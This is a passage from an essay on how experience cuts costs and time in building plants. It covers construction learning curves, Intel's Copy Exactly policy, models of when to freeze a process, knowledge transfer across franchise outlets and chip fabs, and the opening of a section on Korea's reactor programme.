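Potter's earlier essay also uses a series of identical apartment buildings from the United Nations report. Hours per floor fell from building to building, but rose slightly each time the crews began a new one. Potter treats these rises as small resets. The UN Economic Commission for Europe explained the same pattern in the Finnish series of five blocks more simply, saying that the bottom floor of a building involves somewhat different work from the others. The rises were also small compared with the overall fall, so the crews kept most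 of their speed when they moved to the next building.

That series had one site and one design, and improving across different sites is a harder test. One Finnish contractor used the same supervisors and organization on buildings at different sites, and over about five years its labour fell from about nine hours per cubic metre of building to about four. Its methods and machinery also improved, but the commission did not think that this could explain such a large gain. The same report describes a Finnish firm that put up seven buildings of the same basic type with different room layouts, and the figures showed no clear effect of repetition.

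Experience can carry over to a new site, at least when the design and the people in charge stay the same. Potter's argument applies to most ordinary construction, where both usually change. A company that keeps one reference design and one management team should lose less of that experience. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one firm whose technology was also changing.

The studies also show roughly how much labour contractors lose by starting again. On the French towers, the extra hours worked before crews reached full speed were about 6% of the total. In the British studies, the slow early units usually raised the average by 2% to 6%. The Dutch project would have needed 17% fewer hours if all 240 flats had taken as long as the last. If crews started the next project of similar length at full speed, they would therefore save roughly 2% to 17% of the site labour. Shorter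 projects would save a larger share, because more of their work falls in the slow early period.

### Large, complex and customized units

Factory and power-station builders get fewer chances to practise than makers of small products. The United States builds about a million single-family houses a year, by Potter's count, but buys 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans. Even a large factory programme rarely reaches a hundred plants. Each plant takes years to build, which gives crews time to disperse and suppliers time to change their products.

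In the UN Economic Commission for Europe's studies, crews improved more on complicated tasks than on simple ones, but they needed more repetitions to reach a steady speed, especially when the team was large. On small and medium-sized projects, the work often ended before they reached it. Crews building a complicated plant therefore have a lot to learn, and they may leave before they have learned most of it.

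A standard design may have to change from site to site. Potter's list of differences between American building sites includes size, slope, soil, wind, earthquake risk and the position of the utility connections. The country also has about 20,000 authorities that issue building permits. The Dutch houses suggest that even a change in room dimensions can slow crews down, so changes made to suit each site may do the same.

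A large plant may have hundreds of identical columns, pipe supports and machine foundations, and a crew can get faster at building them within a single project. Much of what the time studies measured was repetition of this kind. It makes the first plant cheaper than it would be if every task were different, but it also means that some of the learning people might expect to see in the second plant has already happened in the first.

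### Factory-made modules

One response is to build large parts of the plant in a factory and assemble them on site. Rain then stops less of the work, the same crew can stay together, and the site needs fewer people. The factory can also make modules while another contractor prepares the ground, which saves time even if nobody works any faster.

Evidence that modules deliver large savings is limited. The UN Economic Commission for Europe reported that builders in Czechoslovakia completed 2.82 flats a year per worker with large prefabricated panels, compared with 1.40 by traditional methods. Some of that gain came from better organization, with specialized crews moving from building to building at a set pace. The count may also exclude the workers who made the panels. The new methods cut the construction cost per square metre of living space by only about 8%.

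Potter writes that later factory-built housing has generally not brought substantial gains in efficiency either. The builder has to pay for transport, for extra structure so that the modules can withstand it, and for the connections between them. Because modules are bulky, a factory can usually sell only within about a day's drive, which limits its output. This is why American mobile homes come from dozens of separate factories.

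Industrial plants are probably better suited to modules than houses. A steel frame carrying pumps, pipes and controls is worth far more per truckload than a section of a house, so transport costs matter less. But the MIT reactor models described earlier assume that labour costs fall only slightly faster in a factory than on site. If that is right, most of the benefit of modules would have to come from working in parallel and avoiding interruptions.

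### From faster crews to earlier openings

Only part of the labour saved on site reaches the owner as a lower price. Crews on piece rates keep some of the gain as higher pay. On one Finnish site, the second pair of identical buildings took 15% fewer hours than the first, but the wage bill fell by only 11%. Materials and equipment also make up much of the cost, so a given saving in labour reduces the total by a smaller percentage. Czechoslovak building enterprises calculated that increasing a series from 250 flats to 2,250 would cut the total cost by 9.4%, or about 3% per doubling. This excludes any savings in the factories that made the components.

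Labour savings translate even less directly into shorter projects. The length of a project depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Suppose crews need eight months to put up a factory building and another six to install the machines, while the utility needs fifteen months to connect the site to the grid. If the crews become a fifth faster, they finish in about eleven months instead of fourteen, but the factory still opens after fifteen because it has to wait for the grid connection.

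The same thing happens on a smaller scale within the building work. According to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, if crews have to wait for concrete to harden or share one crane, the contractor can use their extra speed only by employing fewer people.

Repeating a design sometimes shortens construction time without much improving labour productivity. When builders put up six identical blocks in the Darnitsa district of Kiev, output per worker rose only slightly, but their tower cranes did far more work and construction time fell sharply. A study of labour hours alone would have found almost no benefit from the repetition.

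A contractor can also give up some learning to finish sooner. In the railway-mast example, two crews need more total hours than one crew would, but they finish in little more than half the time.

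## Intel's Copy Exactly and when copying beats improving

Factories that learn separately waste experience, as separate crews do. In the 1980s Intel had about six large plants that nominally ran the same technology, but each had its own machines and its own recipes (the settings for every production step). Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing and later chaired the company, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that moving a product from one plant to another was next to impossible. He told the 21 senior manufacturing executives that every plant would use the same recipe and the same equipment. When one asked whether they could vote on it, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes. Intel called the rule Copy Exactly and began using it around 1991.

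### Why Intel's factories kept repeating the same mistakes

A chip plant, or fab, makes circuits on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into dozens or thousands of chips. Engineers work out a new process in a development fab, then transfer it to the production fabs. The industry named the process generations of that period after the size of their smallest features in microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so a 0.5-micron process is newer than a 1.0-micron one.

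Intel published an account of the method in 1998. In the 1.5-micron generation, a few experts had handled each transfer to a new factory with hardly any rules. The product had to pass a long qualification there anyway, so engineers used the transfer to bring in newer machines, a different supplier or a better recipe. This did little harm while processes were simple.

Results were worse at 1.0 micron, where each factory went through the same learning curve on its own. The first production fab, a new building, roughly matched the yields of the development line. Towards the end of the second year their yields diverged, because the development engineers were working on yield while the factory was working on volume. The second and third fabs already made other products and adapted the process to their own equipment and habits. Task forces then spent several months raising their yields, while the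 first fab moved further ahead.

At 0.8 microns, a reliability fault delayed the start of a new factory and the launch of a new product by three months. The factories took about a year to reach equal yields.

Intel's engineers blamed the number of things that could affect a chip. Air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had become important, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had ruined the process. Every change engineers make during a transfer adds another possible cause when something goes wrong, and the time needed to find the actual cause rises much faster than the number of possible ones.

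Such delays are expensive. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) calculate in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that if a fifth of the chips on a wafer fail, each good one costs 25% more, because a fab spends about the same on a wafer however many of its chips work. In their cost simulation of eight processes for making 4-megabit memory chips, one early producer's poor yields added almost $14 per chip compared with the best producer, when a chip cost about $15 before any allowance for scrap. Fabs that started with many defects found it very hard to catch up, especially with the newest processes.

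### How the method works

Intel copied both the equipment and the way people ran the process, down to the finest detail. Engineers could depart from the original only if an exact copy was physically impossible, as with the different mains voltage in European factories, or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive advantage.

The engineers compare the new line with the development line at four levels:

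| Level | What they compare |
|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Gas flows, temperatures and pressures, and anything that might alter them, such as pipe diameters, the number of bends and software versions |
| Results of each step | Thickness, electrical resistance and composition of the layers |
| Groups of steps | Test structures, such as small capacitors and winding metal lines |
| Finished product | The characteristics of the chip itself |

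Engineers apply a statistical test at each level and move to the next only if the lines match. If the lines do not match, the engineers must find and remove the cause, and may not make a compensating adjustment. Suppose a layer comes out 2% too thick because a chamber runs slightly too hot. Shortening that step by 2% would correct the thickness, but the heat may also be changing something that nobody measures, and the fault would turn up later in a form that is harder to trace.

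Intel also had to keep the lines from drifting apart, as they had at 1.0 micron. Change control begins before the transfer. Once managers approve a change, it goes into the development and production lines within a week or on an agreed schedule. An engineer in any factory may propose an improvement, but no factory may adopt one alone. Equipment suppliers, who constantly revise their products, must introduce new versions in the development line first.

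The first machine of each type to arrive in a new factory also counts as a change. Engineers audit it and fill in an equipment difference form, which records how it differs from the original, what could go wrong and how they will correct it. Managers then review the form. Teams from both sites audit both lines during the transfer and for some time afterwards. Everyone works from the same specifications and training documents.

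Much of the difficulty was persuading the engineers. Companies train engineers to improve things and reward them for it, and schools treat copying as cheating. Intel therefore told its engineers that the fastest and most faithful replica would count as the best result ever. It also wrote answers to the objections it expected. One objection was that a pump with fewer bends in its pipe must be acceptable if the pressure is the same. Intel answered that it was not, because the two setups might behave differently as the equipment aged or while the pressure was changing.

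It is less clear how far the copying should go. According to Barrett, Intel's factories have the same paint and tiles, and the policy drives many employees "nuts" because they would like to tune their own plant. According to the 1998 account, however, plants should not spend time and money matching things that have no effect on the process. Paint probably has no effect, but a rule without exceptions may be easier to enforce.

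### What Intel reported, and how far to trust it

Intel first used the full method on its 0.5-micron process. Two new factories started with the same yields as the development line, and the yields of all three then rose together. By the 0.25-micron process, Intel described this as routine. A new factory matched the development line from its first trial wafers and began making products for sale at once, because the engineers were confident the chips would be good.

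Copying also made faults easier to find. During the 0.5-micron transfer, engineers discovered a subtle defect in the chips' metal lines. Because almost everything else was identical, they only had to check the approved exceptions and look for copying errors. They found two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment traced the defect to a typing error made while entering a recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

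After the ramp-up, Intel could also move products between the three sites to use spare capacity, and customers who would normally have tested a second factory's chips themselves were often satisfied without the extra tests.

All of this evidence comes from Intel. The company published its yield curves on a normalized scale, so outsiders cannot see what share of the chips worked. No factory transferred the 0.5-micron process the old way, so there was no control group. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) reports higher output with the method at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 microns, but Gasser worked for Intel too. The comparison with the 1.0-micron generation is also somewhat unfair. Barrett says Intel trained the whole company in statistical process control in the late 1980s, after many visits to Japanese factories, and that manufacturing had improved dramatically by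 1990. Some of the gain Intel credits to copying may come from that training.

The curves also begin with the first wafers, so they show that a copied factory reaches good yields sooner, but not whether builders finish it sooner. Intel may well have saved design work by reusing its layouts, as the reactor builders did, but its figures do not measure this.

A study at the University of California, Berkeley, provides better evidence than Intel's figures because it compared fabs at many firms, including some that did not copy. Appleyard and colleagues report that fabs reduced defects faster when they had the same equipment as the development fab. However, well-run firms may be more likely to buy identical equipment, and large differences between firms remained after the researchers accounted for such practices.

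The same study suggests some limits to copying. Performance was also better when the development fab stood on the same site as the receiving factory, which a firm with many sites can't arrange for every factory. Leading makers of memory chips produce such large volumes that no development fab can fully reproduce production conditions, even with identical machines. For makers of custom chips, who make frequent, small changes to their processes, these practices explained much less of the difference between good and bad performers.

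### When a firm should freeze its recipe

One drawback of copying everything is that a firm also copies old equipment. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, quote a marketing director at an equipment supplier who said that Intel used some of the oldest machines in the business. They report that almost everyone in the industry knew about Copy Exactly, but that most of Intel's competitors preferred to keep changing their processes during ramp-up.

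Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model of a single factory to find out when each side is right. The factory can learn to run its present recipe better, which raises the yield, or it can change the recipe, which lowers the cost of each unit. But a change makes some of what the staff have learned irrelevant. They compare this to a pianist who has practised one piece until it sounds good and then starts on a harder one.

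Let K be the factory's knowledge of its current recipe and Z the total amount by which the firm has improved the recipe so far. At each moment the firm chooses how much to produce, how much effort L to put into learning and how fast, P, to change the recipe. Then:

rate of change of K = α·L − β·P

rate of change of Z = P

cost per good unit = c(Z) / y(K)

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the disruption that each change causes. The yield y rises towards 100% as knowledge grows, and the unit cost c falls as the recipe improves, both with diminishing returns. Learning and change cost money, and each extra unit of either costs more than the last. The firm chooses L, P and its output to maximize total profit over the product's life.

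Terwiesch and Xu prove that the best policy is to leave the recipe unchanged and put all effort into learning while the firm's knowledge is below a threshold, and to start making changes when it is above. The threshold rises as the recipe gets better, because later changes save less. In most earlier models, it was best to make the most changes at the beginning, when an improvement has the longest time to bring benefits. In this model, waiting can be better even if the change itself costs nothing, because it still increases scrap.

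As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a factory starts 10,000 chips a month for a year. Each chip costs $10 to make, whether or not it works, and each working chip sells for $20. Half the chips fail in the first month, and the failure rate falls by a fifth with each month of practice, to 40% in the second month, 32% in the third and so on. Engineers have found a recipe that would cut the cost to $9 per chip, but switching to it would set the factory's knowledge back by two months.

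| When the firm switches | Saving on manufacturing | Sales lost to extra scrap | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $120,000 | $262,000 | −$142,000 |
| After 4 months | $80,000 | $96,000 | −$16,000 |
| After 8 months | $40,000 | $28,000 | $12,000 |
| After 11 months | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Changing the recipe is worthwhile only after the firm has left it alone for about six months, and the benefit is greatest after eight. At eight months only 8% of the chips fail, and losing two months of progress raises that to 13%. At the start, the same setback would raise the failure rate from 50% to 78%.

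The best time to switch depends on what share of the chips work at first and how long the product sells. If 90% of the chips had worked in the first month, switching at once would have gained about $68,000. If the chip had sold for only eight months, there would have been no good time to switch, because scrap would still have been too high when sales ended.

Terwiesch and Xu's own numerical examples give the same pattern in more detail. When the factory begins with little knowledge, the best plan allows no change for the first two periods. The rate of change then rises for a while and falls to zero as the end of the product's life approaches. From these examples and their proofs, they conclude that freezing the recipe is most useful under the following conditions:

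- The firm understands the process poorly when production starts.
- The process is hard to improve, so knowledge is slow to build up.
- Small changes do a lot of damage to yields.
- The product has a short life.
- Demand grows steeply to a high peak, so bad yields would cost many sales.

Leading-edge chips meet all of these conditions, which partly explains why the method came from a chip maker. The Intel Foundation paid for part of the research, but the argument is mathematical, and readers who doubt the conclusion can check its assumptions. The model leaves out chance, so engineers always know what a change will do. It also covers only one factory. Terwiesch and Xu expect a firm with several factories to have further reasons to copy, and Intel's experience with shared improvements and interchangeable sites supports this.

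The same reasoning applies to building plants, though these studies didn't test it there. A firm that redraws its plant gets a better design, but its crews and suppliers lose some of their practice, as the Dutch builders did when the size of the houses changed. The number of plants still to be built matters in the same way as the length of a product's life. A firm with two more to build would probably do best to leave the design alone, but with fifty more, a good improvement has time to make up for the disruption. It then makes sense to save up several improvements and introduce them together once the current version is running well.

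### Experience and the time a chip plant takes

Intel's curves and the Berkeley data cover the period after the machines are installed. Salomon and Martin (2008), in *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, studied a longer period that they call time-to-build, which is the time a firm takes to build a new plant and ramp up its operations. They measured it for a sample of plant projects by memory-chip makers around the world and tested which features of the firm, its competitors and the technology were associated with shorter or longer times.

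Firms with more experience finished projects sooner. Projects also went faster when the industry as a whole had more experience, which suggests that some knowledge passes between competitors. Firms facing rivals with better technology were quicker too, up to a point. Projects abroad and projects that pushed the technological frontier took longer.

This is the closest the chip industry comes to a direct test of whether later plants are ready sooner, and they are, other things being equal. But time-to-build combines construction and ramp-up, so we can't tell from it which got shorter. If Intel's account is a guide, much of the saving may be in the ramp-up. Experience may also partly reflect how good a firm already was at building plants, since better builders are likely to build more of them.

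A chip maker's tenth plant usually runs a much newer process than its first, so the delay that comes with new technology works against the gain from experience. This may be one reason why the industry's building times have not fallen sharply. According to *Global Delivery of Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities*, the industry's target for starting a new plant's first wafers was 23 months in 1997 and was expected to fall to 13 months by 2006. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from groundbreaking to production for 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses regional averages of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the same data, which VerWey compiled in 2021. These averages cannot show whether builders met the target, because a plant starts its first wafers before it reaches production and the data span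 thirty years. They do suggest that a plant normally took about two years, even in an industry that built several hundred of them.

### Copying a process that is not ready

Intel still describes its factories much as it did in the 1990s. On its website, Intel calls them a network "integrated as one factory", to which it transfers each new process identically from a central development fab. The factories and the development fab then keep improving the process together. Intel's *Annual Report* for 2024 places the development site in Oregon, where engineers design and validate new processes before other plants adopt them.

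Intel still fell behind its competitors for several years because of major delays with its 10-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes, as CRN's *Intel's 9 Biggest Moves Under Pat Gelsinger* recounts. (These names no longer refer to the size of any particular feature.) A Citi analyst quoted in Fortune (2024) put Intel almost two years behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its customer AMD when Pat Gelsinger became chief executive in 2021. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death*, a hostile but well-known commentary, blames the 10-nanometre failure on years of fab mismanagement.

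None of these accounts attributes the delays to Copy Exactly. The delays show that copying can do little until there is a good process to copy, not that copying fails. The method makes a new factory's yield match the development line's. If 80% of the chips work in Oregon, about 80% will work in the copy, and if 30% work in Oregon, both factories will scrap about 70% of their output. Intel's engineers knew this in 1998, when they warned against using the method during development because that stage needs experiments, which the discipline of copying would discourage.

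A recipe with a basic flaw has to be changed, because practice won't remove the flaw. Terwiesch and Xu's model leaves out this case. It assumes that any recipe will approach a yield of 100% with enough learning, so a firm that understands its process poorly should freeze the recipe and practise. Since a poor yield can come from either a flawed recipe or poor execution, engineers have to judge which is the problem. Even a sound recipe can ramp slowly despite Copy Exactly. Intel had trouble raising yields on its 0.18-micron Pentium chips around 1999, and AMD took part of the market for fast personal computers.

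Firms nevertheless have good reasons to start copying early. Memory-chip prices drop so quickly that, in Appleyard and colleagues' simulation, arriving late cost more than arriving with poor yields. Intel announced with its 2025 results that its latest process, 18A, had gone into high-volume production in both Oregon and Arizona. Reuters' *Intel publishes 2025 annual report* describes 18A's yields as still improving. In 2025 the company also put process development and volume manufacturing under one executive. The aim was better yields and a faster ramp-up, according to *Three senior execs to retire from Intel Foundry* on the trade site 3DTested.

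A utility gives up less than a chip maker by running its first reactor for a while before copying the design, because electricity, unlike chips, does not lose most of its value within three years. The reactor's faults also take longer to appear, and they are much more expensive to correct in ten finished copies than in one.

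## How well experience passes between sites of one firm

A firm that copies a plant hopes the new one will start at the level of performance the last one reached. Intel came close to this with its yields by copying almost everything, but most firms copy less strictly and fail to transfer some of the experience gained at the earlier site.

The share of the old site's experience that the new one can use makes a large difference. Suppose the old site has made 1,000 units on an 80% curve, and its first unit cost 100. If Wright's formula counts a share of those 1,000 units as the new site's own experience, the new site's first unit costs the following:

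| Share of experience the new site can use | Cost of its first unit |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 46 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 50% | 14 |
| All | 11 |

Costs fall most over the first units built, so a new site that can use only a tenth of the old site's experience still starts at about a quarter of the old site's original cost, though this is about twice the old site's current cost.

### Stores with the same owner

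The best-known measurements of transfer between sites come from pizza stores. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) uses a year and a half of weekly data from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, which belonged to the same chain but had ten different owners. Unit costs fell significantly as stores gained experience. A store also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners. The stores rapidly lost what they had learned.

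All the stores were in one part of one state, so being close together was not enough for experience to pass between them. Kalnins and Mayer (2004) suggest a reason in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*. They argue that much of what an owner learns is hard to put into words and specific to a place, while the company that sells the franchise usually writes down what it learns. On this view, the company's experience should help outlets everywhere, while an owner's should mainly help those nearby.

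Distance may matter even within one company. Lapré cites a study of American hotels in which regional chains benefited more from their own experience than national chains did.

A company that owns and runs all its plants is like one person who owns several stores in a pizza chain. If it instead licenses its design to independent operators, it is more like the chain itself, and less of the experience it hasn't written down will probably pass between plants.

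### Knowledge in systems and knowledge in people

Knowledge is easier for a firm to copy when it is in the tools, layout and procedures than when it is in people's heads. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson found a clear case of the easier kind at a car assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks of production. When a second shift started, its cars had about as few defects as the first shift's, although its workers had missed those early weeks. Workers helped find the faults, but most of the knowledge ended up in the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work.

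Epple, Argote and Murphy had earlier studied a vehicle plant that went from one shift to two, and also found that much of the first shift's knowledge passed to the second. But the two shifts shared the same machines, which makes transfer easier than between plants, where someone has to repeat the corrections on a second set of machines.

Less knowledge carried over to new products than to new workers. New versions of the car started with more defects than the versions already on the line. *Learning and Forgetting* similarly finds that only part of a firm's production experience passed from one generation of an aircraft to the next. A repeat build avoids this loss as long as the design stays the same.

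In ambulance companies, much more of the knowledge leaves with the staff. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) tracked individual paramedics through records of calls to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. The companies lost experience because some paramedics left and because those who stayed lost some of their skill, and departures had twice the effect.

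In the simplest form of their model, a company keeps, from one period to the next, a share λ of the experience of staff who stay and a share γ of the experience of staff who have left. Turnover then accounts for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) of the forgetting. If λ is 0.95 and γ is 0.85, turnover accounts for two-thirds of it.

An ambulance company has to send whichever crew is near and free, so it can't rely on its organization to make up for a weak paramedic. A factory can make up for a weak worker more easily. David and Brachet describe the evidence on turnover from other industries as mixed.

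### Copying the visible part

A company can also copy an arrangement without copying what made it work. Lapré describes a maker of tyre cord that ran one production line as a learning laboratory, which it called a model line. In the line's quality projects, teams worked out both why a fault occurred and how to fix it in normal production, and projects of this kind reduced scrap faster. When the company set up model lines in its other plants, the results fell short of expectations. The company had not won over the managers there, and the teams lacked the mix of knowledge needed to solve problems that crossed departments.

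Projects that explained a fault without producing a tested remedy slowed the reduction in scrap, and they often came from experts in the company's central research department. A head office should therefore probably test lessons in a working plant before passing them on.

Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski built a theory around this difficulty. Their *Replication as Strategy* (2001) divides growth by copying into two phases. The firm first explores, refining its way of doing business until it has a version that works, and then fixes that version and reproduces it on a large scale. They call the example that the firm copies the template, and the knowledge behind it the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, explains the core as the full and correct specification of which features are worth copying and where they would work, which the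 template only approximates.

Managers cannot identify a successful site's Arrow core just by observing the site, because some of what they see has no effect and some of what matters is unwritten habit. According to the theory, firms should therefore copy the site accurately first and adapt the new one once it performs as well as the original, partly because this makes faults easier to trace, as Intel found.

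### What happened to outlets that departed from the plan

Franchise chains have enough outlets to test this advice. Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, studied a large American chain that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. An early version of the research, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. The chain recommended 12 products and a target share of sales for each, from 36% for the most important to 2% for the least. The researchers compared each outlet's sales with this list.

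During the study 111 outlets closed, after an average of 3.4 years. An outlet was twice as likely to fail if its sales mix was one standard deviation further from the recommended one. The risk also doubled if the share of its sales from products not on the list was one standard deviation larger. The researchers controlled for outlet size, past growth, changes of owner and local competition.

The effect is large, but only about 4.5% of the outlets closed, so most of those that departed from the plan survived. Some of the failing outlets may also have started selling other things because business was already bad. Allowing for past growth reduces this problem but does not remove it. The researchers had no cost figures, so they could not tell whether the most faithful outlets made the most profit.

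A second study, *Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008), followed the transfer of a franchise system to 23 countries, where a master licensee in each was responsible for building a network of outlets. Networks grew faster where the licensee copied the original method of expansion more exactly. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, adapting the plan to local conditions may hold back growth for several years.

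Szulanski worked on both studies, and both follow systems that were already successful enough to spread, so neither can show what happens to a firm that faithfully copies a poor template. They also measure survival and growth in retail services, where a familiar brand brings in customers. A power station does not attract customers by looking familiar, so some of the benefit of uniformity would not apply to it.

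### When copying does harm

Copying only part of a successful operation can leave a site worse off. Suppose one plant keeps few spare parts and services its machines every night. If a sister plant copies the low stock but not the nightly servicing, each breakdown will stop its line for longer than before.

Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, used a computer simulation in which firms copy practices from a high performer and the value of one practice can depend on which others a firm uses. Copying everything was only occasionally the best choice. The best amount to copy depended on how similar the firms were, how much their practices depended on one another and how long they could wait for results. When practices interacted, the strategy that worked best for similar firms in the long run was the worst in the short run.

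In the simulation, copying brings in good practices and also pushes a firm out of its old habits, so that it searches for something better. The search probably costs money before it brings gains, which would be one reason the ranking changes with time.

Even a firm that tries to copy everything makes mistakes. Csaszar and Siggelkow describe models by the strategy scholar Jan Rivkin in which imperfect copying becomes more costly as practices become more interdependent. A firm copying itself has the greatest advantage over an outside imitator when the business is moderately complex. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a plant works only if every important detail is right, the firm copies each detail correctly 99.9% of the time, and an imitator manages 99%:

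| Details that must all be right | Chance that the firm's copy works | Chance that the imitator's copy works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | almost none |
| 5,000 | under 1% | almost none |

Both succeed with few details but fail with thousands. The firm then cannot rely on copying alone and has to find and correct mistakes at the new site, which is a large part of ramp-up. The percentages are too pessimistic because real plants usually work despite a few wrong details, but a firm's own experience helps most in the middle rows.

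The simulation describes firms that already have their own practices. A new plant has none, which strengthens the case for copying everything at the start. But its workforce, suppliers and climate are local, and a practice that depended on those of the original plant may not work there. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of Western companies selling shampoo in India, which need smaller packs because customers there prefer to buy less at a time at a lower price. Factories face similar choices when skilled repair workers are scarce or labour is cheap compared with machines.

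### Opening new sites at the expense of old ones

Copying also takes up the time of the people who keep existing sites running well. In *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, Dimo Ringov and three colleagues used monthly records from a franchise chain, almost certainly the same photocopying and business-services chain, that opened 2,444 outlets between 1991 and 2000. Regional managers had to open new outlets and check that existing ones followed the chain's required routines. Some expanded much faster than others, with one region opening 17 outlets in a year when another opened 3.

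Existing outlets departed further from the routines when their region was opening new outlets faster. The effect was weaker for older outlets and in regions whose managers had dealt with outlets that failed after neglecting the routines. It was also weaker where the pace of openings had varied in the past, perhaps because those managers had more practice at switching between opening outlets and overseeing existing ones.

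Ringov and colleagues quote an earlier account of a district manager at the fast-food chain Hardee's who spent over half her time for several weeks opening a single restaurant, while also responsible for several others. A working plant could similarly lose attention when a manufacturer moves its best engineers to start up the next one. Unless the company also recorded any lost output at the old plant, the new plant's ramp-up would make the programme look better than it was. A firm opening one plant every few years can spare those engineers more easily than one opening ten at once.

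### Successive ramp-ups

Letmathe and Rößler (2019), in *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups*, found in a laboratory study that people who had been through one ramp-up learned faster in the next, and that watching and imitating others helped them learn the new tasks. A laboratory avoids a problem with company data, where better-run firms may also carry out more ramp-ups. But starting up a real plant involves many teams and machines at once, so the size of the effect may be quite different there.

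The experiment supports sending people who have started up one plant to start up the next, instead of only the manuals. Letmathe and Rößler also advise managers to consider workers' previous experience when assigning tasks during a ramp-up.

A company can start its second plant faster than its first by spending more on it, even if little experience carries over. Jovanovic and Nyarko warn that much apparent learning by doing comes from costly early investment, such as training the workforce, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment to work. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how many engineers worked on each start-up, but firms rarely publish those numbers.

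### Learning across the chip industry

The largest recent estimate of how experience spreads comes from contract chip makers, which produce chips that other companies design. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of the design companies to estimate how quickly the producers' costs fell with experience, after allowing for wages, chip quality and competition. The data cover prices and orders from 2004 to 2019 and exclude memory chips.

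In their model, a producer's experience H with one technology is

H = 1 + own output + α·(own output of other technologies) + μ·(other countries' output of the same technology)

All outputs are cumulative, and cost is proportional to H raised to the power γ. The estimates are 0.18 for α, 0.14 for μ and −0.36 for γ. A producer therefore learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad with the same technology, and costs fall by about 22% each time H doubles.

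If a producer has made 1 million wafers with a given technology and 2 million with others, and foreign producers have made 10 million with that technology, its experience counts as about 2.76 million wafers. Roughly half of that comes from abroad, because foreign output is so much larger than its own. A newcomer would start with the equivalent of more than a million wafers of experience.

The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which kinds of experience the model includes. It was 4.5% when the model counted only a producer's own output of the same technology, 12.4% when it also counted the producer's other technologies, and 22.3% when it added foreign output. The estimates differ because Chinese factories entered the 90-nanometre generation at lower prices than factories in Taiwan and Japan had initially charged, and the Chinese prices then fell slowly. If the model leaves out foreign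 experience, this slow fall implies weak learning. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the low starting price partly to what others had already learned. They acknowledge that a temporary subsidy for new producers could also explain it, though they found similar patterns in other countries.

This seems to contradict the pizza study, in which nothing passed between owners. The difference may be that chip factories share customers and equipment makers. A design company that has solved a problem with a Taiwanese factory can take the solution to a Chinese one, and a toolmaker such as the Dutch company ASML sells improved machines to both. Goldberg and colleagues think channels like these are likely, but their data cannot identify them, and firms or governments can close them by restricting access to technology.

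The survey gives the country where each wafer was made, but not the factory. Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as having one producer, which is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but hides any transfer between TSMC's plants. The 18% figure describes what passes between technologies within a country, not between sites. They also had to infer costs from prices. Their results make it plausible that a new chip plant starts with much of other people's experience, but they do not measure how much better a firm's second plant starts than its first.

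### From running a site to building one

Studies of pizza stores, car plants and chip factories apply most directly to ramp-up and normal operation, where staff repeat a process that another site already runs. Researchers can track costs or defects from week to week because these sites make the same product repeatedly, but a firm builds each site only once. The pizza study covered a year and a half, less time than a typical chip plant takes to build, and none of the franchise studies measured how long it took to fit out a shop.

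A company employs the operators of its plants, but contractors and subcontractors usually employ most of the people who build them. If experience stays within a firm, as it did among pizza stores with the same owner, much of what people learn about building a plant may stay with the contractor. A manufacturer that hires a new contractor for each site could lose that knowledge, and a contractor could take it to the manufacturer's competitors. Nobody has tested this with data like those from the pizza stores, but it fits the losses that builders suffered when they changed crews.

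Gaps between projects also matter. Operators practise every day, but a crew that has finished one plant's foundations may wait months or years to lay the next. The Liberty shipyards probably lost experience more slowly than the early estimate of about a quarter each month. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a passage in which César Hidalgo says that Peter Thompson later allowed for other influences and put the loss at 3% to 6% a month. At Thompson's rates, a builder that starts a similar job every six months would keep 69% to 83% of its experience from one job to the next. After a two-year gap, it would keep 23% to 48%.

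## Korea's run of similar reactors

South Korea avoided long gaps between reactor projects for several decades. According to Asia Business Daily's *Construction of Korea’s First Nuclear Power Plant ‘Kori Unit 1’*, Hyundai Engineering & Construction has never gone more than five years without building a reactor since 1971 and has built about 63% of the country's nuclear plants. One state-controlled utility group ordered all of Korea's plants, and from the late 1980s it mostly ordered pairs of similar reactors. People who argue that repetition makes reactors cheaper and quicker to build often point to Korea.

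### Taking over an imported design

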